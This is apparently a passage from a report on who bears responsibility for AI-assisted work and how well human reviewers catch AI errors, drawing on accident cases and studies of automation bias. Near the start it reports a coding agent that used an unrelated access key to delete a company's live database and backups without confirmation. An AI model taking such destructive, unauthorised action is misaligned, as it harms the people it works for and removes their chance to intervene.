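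Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful trips around the same route, and that the NTSB should not have named the operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause. (He is not the Green who surveyed the government policies.) Boredom may explain why an operator's gaze wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for watching a television programme. Vasquez broke a clear safety rule and had a real chance to prevent the death, so she is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. The critics have a stronger case about the consequences, because the NTSB found serious failures by both the operator and the company, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

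In the PocketOS case there was no time for anyone to step in. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, interviewed Jeremy Crane, whose company runs software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It found an access key in an unrelated file, and the key turned out to permit almost any action. In nine seconds, with Crane at his computer, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

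Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, blamed the agent, Railway and an industry that he thinks is quicker to advertise safety than to deliver it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and its keys worked across environments. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to live systems. Both points are fair, since Railway could have required confirmation, Cursor and Anthropic could have built an agent that stopped to ask, and PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere. As the founder, Crane could tell his side to a large audience. An employee who had started the same agent might have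 found it much harder to direct attention to the suppliers.

Less is public about Amazon, which began requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted code changes after the outages of its shopping site. Internal documents had linked a trend of incidents to such changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated wiki. By that account the engineer made the final mistake, but whoever maintained the wiki or let the agent rely on it could have prevented the bad advice. The new rule will help if senior engineers have time to read the changes and can reject them, but otherwise it just adds a second person to blame for a bad change.

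Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report that was prepared partly with AI and contained invented references. The firm had also accepted the work, allowed the use of AI and could have checked the references before delivery. The refund does not show who took the blame inside the firm.

### Feeling responsible for a machine's work

News coverage of a few accidents is limited evidence about how people assign blame, because the accidents differ in many ways. Experiments are more controlled, and some have examined how responsible people feel when a machine does part of the work.

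People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Of those who wrote explicit rules for it, about 75% asked for honest reports. Among those who only set a goal, on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit, the figure was between 12% and 16%. This group could get dishonest reports without telling the machine to cheat. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents, and participants were giving instructions rather than reviewing results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a clerk treats an invoice. But it does suggest that people feel less bound by ordinary standards when a machine acts for them, especially if their instructions are vague.

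Research on operators also supports this argument. Green cites studies in which automation weakened people's sense of control and responsibility. Faas and colleagues followed statistics tutors who gave feedback on an AI learning assistant. The tutors kept doubting whether their feedback made any difference, even after the researchers improved the reviewing software. The finding is modest because there were so few tutors, but their doubt was reasonable because the course team had made little use of their feedback. Aquino mentions a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to carefully review documents they believed an "AI employee" had produced.

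An employer can therefore make someone formally responsible without that person feeling responsible. Whether holding reviewers accountable makes them check more carefully is a separate question.

### "You own the output"

Company policies on AI often amount to "you own the output". Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, told the company's magazine that "the only accountable entity is the human being". Chatbot providers similarly warn users that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information.

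Rossi is right that a program cannot answer for anything, but "the human being" might be the clerk, the finance manager or an engineer at the provider. Her colleague James Cook gives Aquino the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates the employee's entitlement, suggests dates and submits the request. If it gets something wrong, human resources, the IT department, the compliance team or the manager of the process might be responsible, and Cook wants companies to make clear who is.

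Sign-off is fair to a reviewer only if they have enough time to check, enough information to recognise an error, the authority to stop the work, and protection from punishment for using that authority. Poland's public employment service met none of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers could formally override the result. According to People Managing People, which draws on the European Data Protection Supervisor's account, they had too many cases and too little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. They could not easily judge from the screen whether a category suited the job seeker. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides because these, unlike agreement with the algorithm, drew attention from their superiors.

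The invoice clerk may fail the first condition without anyone noticing. Checking 10,000 invoices at a minute each takes 167 hours, more than the 160 working hours in a month. A clerk who approves them all in that time has skimmed some, and a policy that makes the clerk responsible for every output punishes them for a workload that somebody else set.

People Managing People recommends counting how often staff have overruled the tool in the past six months and finding out what happened to them afterwards. The count is hard to interpret, because a very accurate tool gives staff little to overrule and some reviewers overrule too often. What happened to the staff is more informative. If the last clerk who held up a payment run got a warning for missing a target, the others will have learned not to do the same.

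### Why somebody's name still matters

Defenders of sign-off can reply that spreading responsibility widely is likely to leave nobody answerable. If the clerk can blame the tool, the manager can blame the provider and the provider can point to its manual, a supplier whose payment went astray has nobody to complain to. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. No technician took the blame, but so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible.

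Aviation shows that making one named person responsible can work. US rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft for decades, while automation took over more of the flying and air travel became much safer. The rule may not have caused that improvement, and Elish thinks it puts too little responsibility on manufacturers and regulators. But it also gives the pilot final authority over the flight, and few clerks have that kind of authority over an invoice tool.

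The die-roll experiment also gives the defenders some support. If people behave worse when they act through a machine, there is good reason to name someone as responsible for the instructions. But this is a reason to name the person who sets the tool's goals, not the one who checks its output at the end.

The reply therefore supports naming somebody, but gives little reason to name the most junior person available. A finance manager who chose the tool, set the number of invoices per hour and can switch it off can't easily disown the result. The clerk can still answer for errors that a careful clerk would have caught. If an invoice plainly shows €1,250 and the clerk had time to read it but approved €12,500, the mistake is the clerk's. If the tool misreads credit notes and nobody has told the clerk, the fault lies with the manager who never tested it on credit notes, or with the provider that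 knew about the problem and didn't disclose it.

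## Do people catch the errors of a tool they supervise?

Blaming a clerk for a missed error is fair only if a careful person in the same job would usually have caught it. Psychologists tested how well people supervise machines long before offices had AI tools, and their oldest experiments used little more than a clock face.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Wartime radar operators missed signals during long watches, a problem Norman Mackworth studied in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. About a dozen times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person had to press a key. During a two-hour watch, people missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour. The jumps were no harder to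 see at the end, so people missed more of them because their attention declined.

A clerk who approves invoices has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, because every invoice needs a click. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment who had to approve each of a coding agent's commands caught fewer dangerous ones as the session went on. Watching an agent work and stepping in when necessary is closer to the clock test.

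Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. This leaves people with the monitoring, which they do badly when little happens. They also get less practice at the task, so they are less able to take over when the machine fails. If the machine bases its decisions on more information than a person can follow, the person can check only whether the results look acceptable.

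Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, measured how an automated system's reliability affects how well people supervise it. Volunteers in a computer flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They had to step in whenever it missed one. Volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout caught only 33% of the faults it missed. Those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught 82%.

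In another experiment, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures. Complacency therefore depends partly on what else the person has to do, and a clerk who approves invoices between phone calls has a harder job than one who only checks invoices.

### Errors of omission and commission

An automated aid can make people worse at noticing a problem than they would be without it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half of the students also had an aid that announced the events and was nearly always right. All of the students knew that the gauges were always right.

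Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time (commission errors). The gauges gave them the information they needed in both cases, but the aid changed how often they looked at the gauges or how much weight they gave them.

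Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how a person with several tasks divides their attention. If a tool is nearly always right, looking away from it usually does no harm, and every day without a noticed error makes it easier to look away again. If the tool then fails to flag a problem, the person misses it. If the tool recommends the wrong thing, the person does not look for contrary evidence, or looks at it without taking it in.

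Checking a reliable tool less often can be reasonable. Someone with three jobs should spend less time on the one a machine usually gets right. But people judge a tool by the errors they notice, and they notice fewer once they have stopped looking. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice and instructions do not prevent them.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

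People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

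People who rarely find a target miss more of them partly because they give up each search sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues found that people also become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms. If the same holds for reviewers, both their catch rate and their overcorrection rate would fall as the tool improves.

That complicates the invoice example, in which review became harmful once the tool's error rate fell to 1% because the reviewer carried on as before. If instead the catch rate drops to 50% and overcorrection to 0.5%, the reviewer catches 50 of the month's 100 errors and adds about 50, so the total stays about the same.

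Most experiments with AI give reviewers far more errors to find than they would meet at work. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how radiologists respond to AI and to frequent cancers, using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found cancer in about six women per 1,000. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in experiments with many planted errors, although they may also take more care when a real patient or customer is involved.

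### Teachers reviewing a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals correct an AI's mistake as readily as a colleague's. They surveyed 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the other half that an AI system had.

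Teachers who reviewed a harsh grade they thought came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, while those who thought the harsh grade came from AI ended up 1.59 points away, about 14% further. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50 points.

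For lenient grades, the average gaps were 1.94 points with a colleague's label and 1.82 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, an analysis of all the teachers together found that the AI label widened the gap more when the grade was harsh. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the comparison between a colleague and an AI before collecting data. The public part of the registration does not mention harsh and lenient grades, so the contrast between them particularly needs repeating.

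Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence is weak, because they asked for the teachers' opinions only after the grading, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper advises caution, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

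The label explains only a small part of the uncorrected error. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still removed, on average, only about half of a three-point error, even though the list showed them which parts of the answer were right. Some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers' own standards, since the experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion. But the task was easier than real grading, where nobody has already marked each part of the answer.

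### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong suggestions from a tool can mislead even very experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study did not use a deployed tool, and its 30% error rate is much higher than a hospital should accept, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI rather than how often they make mistakes in a clinic.

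More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors could ignore the recommendations, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

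Doctors with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the unaltered ones scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20. This average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial compared wrong advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. A larger trial, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations but gave them to both groups because it was testing a remedy.

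*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without seeing an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background, and the doctors couldn't see its suggestions or consult any other source. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

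When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first choice matched one of its leading suggestions 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Doctors and the assistant evidently made some of the same mistakes independently, so counting every wrong agreement as automation bias would greatly overstate that bias. Seeing the suggestions may explain the 17-point difference, but the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

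### What experience protects against

Experienced people are usually better at resisting wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. For people without medical training, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy changed little when the AI was wrong, and medical students fell between the two groups. Experienced doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, which beginners may know too little to do.

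Even the doctors deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before forming their own. Reviewers at work almost always see the tool's answer first, because it is what they have been asked to review.

How much experience protects against a tool's errors varies with the task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who saw false AI alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But in the 2023 mammography study, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so seniority alone is not a reason to trust a sign-off.

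Less experienced people may also gain the most from a good tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. An employer who gives a tool to junior staff may therefore see results improve on average while the tool's mistakes go unnoticed.

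Reviewers can catch errors well when they know for themselves what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a sentence that nobody spoke. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which one AI-drafted discharge note recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

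Missing information is harder to notice. The same audit found six drafts that left something out. When the six doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they omitted the same item 58% of the time, so most of the omissions were probably minor. But a reviewer who would not have thought to include an item is unlikely to notice that the tool left it out.

Doctors may defer less to AI tools in a real clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments, and could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show how many of its errors they caught.

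### Programmers checking an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) closely tracked where reviewers' checking failed. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect, in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not prove the code correct.

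Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They were not simply clicking "approve", as their progress through the 71 cases shows:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Looked at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
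| Fixed the defect | 26, plus two by other routes |

The largest drop was between participants who checked something and those who checked the right thing. In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again could not reveal this, nor could a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance would not have come to zero. Asking the agent to "check" its own code was usually a generic check too. Similarly, an invoice clerk who carefully adds up the total again won't find out that the tool put the invoice in the wrong account.

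Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the result. In 79% of the failed cases with a confidence rating, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the code met every requirement. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went to fixing the defect rather than checking more carefully.

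Participants who knew the subject better fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The groups are small, but the pattern agrees with the studies of doctors.

A visible failure made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They may have learned to check better, or just realised that the tasks contained traps.

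These results support the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's output is not enough to catch its errors reliably. But the tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks like these, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in their actual work.

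### When people reject good advice

People can also trust a tool too little, especially after they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

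*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a similar problem in 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians reported losing confidence in an AI adviser when some of its responses did not fit the case, and they ignored many of its useful recommendations. The adviser was part of their usual records system, so this evidence comes from ordinary work.

Reviewers do not always judge well when to reject a tool's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they rejected its recommendation in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those 104 cases, compared with 379 of the 395 in which they accepted the recommendation. Professors rejected the AI's advice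 more often than junior doctors did, but were right in fewer than half of those cases.

Over the whole study, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors but changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with their original answer. A second look can also create doubt, which is one way people overcorrect.

Expertise can make this problem worse. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial decision even though the AI supported it. A more independent-minded reviewer may therefore catch more of a tool's errors but also overrule it more often when it is right.

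Complacency and aversion can affect the same person in the same week. A clerk who hasn't noticed an error for a month may stop reading the invoices, then find an absurd error and start changing codes that were right. In both cases the clerk is responding to the errors they happen to see, which may have little to do with how many the tool makes.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Because the results used different scales, the researchers converted them to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how widely individual results vary. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

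People with AI did considerably better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
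| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for supervision. In one study, people made judgments on two tasks with the same kind of interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each. When classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with help, still below the 73% they would have reached by accepting all the AI's answers.

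The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds, and people working with it were wrong about 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. With the hotel reviews, the AI was wrong about 27% and people working with it were wrong about 31%, so they must have replaced at least 5.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

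This is a problem for the approval view in particular, because if a tool becomes better than its reviewers at a routine task, having them make the final choice will tend to reduce accuracy. In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence also had no significant benefit on average.

The average may not apply to every office, because results varied enormously between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that people and AI each did the part they were better at. The analysis also excluded tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Many experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong, as an employee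 might over several months.

The loss remains when newer studies are included. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated October 2026 update of the meta-analysis, covers 1,955 results and finds that people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results could also be compared with AI alone. Among these, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the new result is not good evidence that combinations are getting worse.

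*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), published a month later, found the opposite in its own data. People improved by an average of 16 percentage points when they worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and by 24 points with GPT-4o. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone. They did better than they had alone even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers.

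These people could question the AI while they worked on a problem, but a clerk who receives a finished code and an "approve" button has much less chance to. Both models were also old by late 2026, and people may find it harder to add anything to the work of a model that is far better than they are.

### Why one catch rate cannot serve for every job

The same people can have very different catch rates on different tasks. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the task about charges and refunds, and 8% of those in another task. Suppose two invoice clerks had those catch rates, and each also wrongly changed 1% of the correct codes. If 200 of a month's 10,000 invoices had errors, there would be 148 errors after the first clerk's review and 282 after the second's. Their employers would rightly reach opposite conclusions about whether review reduces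 errors in their own office.

Differences in how hard outputs are to check may explain much of this variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A clerk can compare an amount with the invoice in a few seconds, but to know that a hired van was for the office move, they have to remember the move or ask someone.

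A job's catch rate is therefore an average over different kinds of error, and it changes when the mixture changes. Suppose that half of the invoice tool's 200 errors are wrong amounts, of which the clerk catches 90%, and half are wrong accounts, of which the clerk catches 30%. The overall catch rate is 60%. The provider then fixes the wrong amounts. The tool now makes only 100 errors, but the catch rate falls to 30%, even though the clerk is just as careful, because only the wrong accounts remain. If the clerk still wrongly changes 1% of the correct codes, the month ends with 169 errors, compared with 100 without review.

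People can't see this mixture from the tool's overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A company that wants to know its catch rate has to measure it on its own work, with the staff who do the reviewing and at their normal pace. A small test may be too imprecise to be useful. If a manager plants 30 wrong codes and the clerk finds 18, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 77%. If the tool gets 2% of codes wrong and the clerk wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones, review removes more errors than it adds only when the catch rate is above 49%, so the manager still wouldn't know whether the checking helps. Finding 120 of 200 planted errors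 would narrow the range to between about 53% and 67%. The manager would have to spread those errors over many months, because a sudden run of mistakes would make the clerk more alert and raise the catch rate above its usual level.

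## Can the work be designed so that reviewing succeeds?

If a clerk catches only 40% of the invoice tool's errors, the manager can change the job before deciding that the clerk can't do it. The manager or the software's designer decides when the clerk sees the tool's answer, what else is on the screen, how many invoices the clerk reads in one sitting, and what happens after the clerk misses an error. Researchers have tested changes to all of these. Several make people accept fewer wrong answers, but some also make them reject more right ones, and most take up time the tool was supposed to save.

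### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

A clerk who has already written "relocation" for the van hire can easily see that the tool's "travel" is different, but a clerk who sees "travel" first has to think of a reason to doubt it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that earlier experiments disagree about how much it helps people to decide for themselves before seeing an AI's answer. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people working with an algorithm performed better if they made their own judgment first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first took no longer, perhaps because a radiologist has to study the X-ray anyway.

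*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a newer study by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, gave 70 clinicians an AI system built for comparing opinions. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Everett and colleagues report 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% when clinicians used conventional resources. The order made little difference, so the benefit may have come from the AI's advice or from comparing the two opinions.

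When the AI gave its diagnoses after the clinician, it often repeated the clinician's conclusions, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a later check of 58 cases, the AI's output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the clinician went first and 3% of those where the AI went first. An office that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the clerk's answer from the tool as well as the tool's answer from the clerk.

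People can also answer part of a question without seeing the tool's answer to the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the others. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

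Under selective escalation, a company would send low-confidence cases to a person. For those invoices, the software could hide the proposed account and ask the clerk what the company bought and what it was for. The clerk might type "van for the office move," supplying the missing fact before the tool's answer can influence them.

### Making people pause

Some interfaces make people think before they can continue, for example by asking for a reason why the AI might be wrong. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people disliked the designs that worked best.

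Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two exercises for reviewers on 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

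People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. That was the only significant difference in overreliance between groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of question matters, but it does not show that either question is better than none. Participants also rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably have picked the one that led to more overreliance.

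A pause can even backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. A pause also adds no knowledge, so a clerk who doesn't know how to code a credit note still won't know after a ten-second delay. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to doctors' diagnostic failures as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

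Compulsory checkpoints do not guarantee that users will be sceptical. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with a tool for reviewing scientific literature, which stopped for their approval at three points. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. The survey measured attitudes and did not record how carefully anyone checked.

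### Explanations

A tool can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and a reviewer may mistake that fluency for competence instead of using the explanation to find the error. In the experiment on skin conditions, explanations helped people without medical training when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares decisions about tutoring made by tutors and by people recruited online. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. With the suggestion alone, the tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the online participants on about 76%. With written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Plausible reasoning may therefore remove some of the protection that experience gives, although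 the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the tutors lost their advantage.

An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against something other than the tool. If a tool codes an invoice for an office move as "travel", the explanation "This supplier usually provides travel services" makes the code sound sensible. A link to the purchase order, which names the office move, lets the clerk find out that the code is wrong.

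### Practice on failures, and planted errors

People can also learn about a tool's failures by seeing them happen. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though they were still somewhat complacent.

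General training in AI may not be enough. ChatGPT's altered advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had received AI training. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the training may still have helped somewhat. An accounts department could offer more specific training by giving new reviewers 50 invoices that its own tool had miscoded, mixed with correct ones, and going through the results with them.

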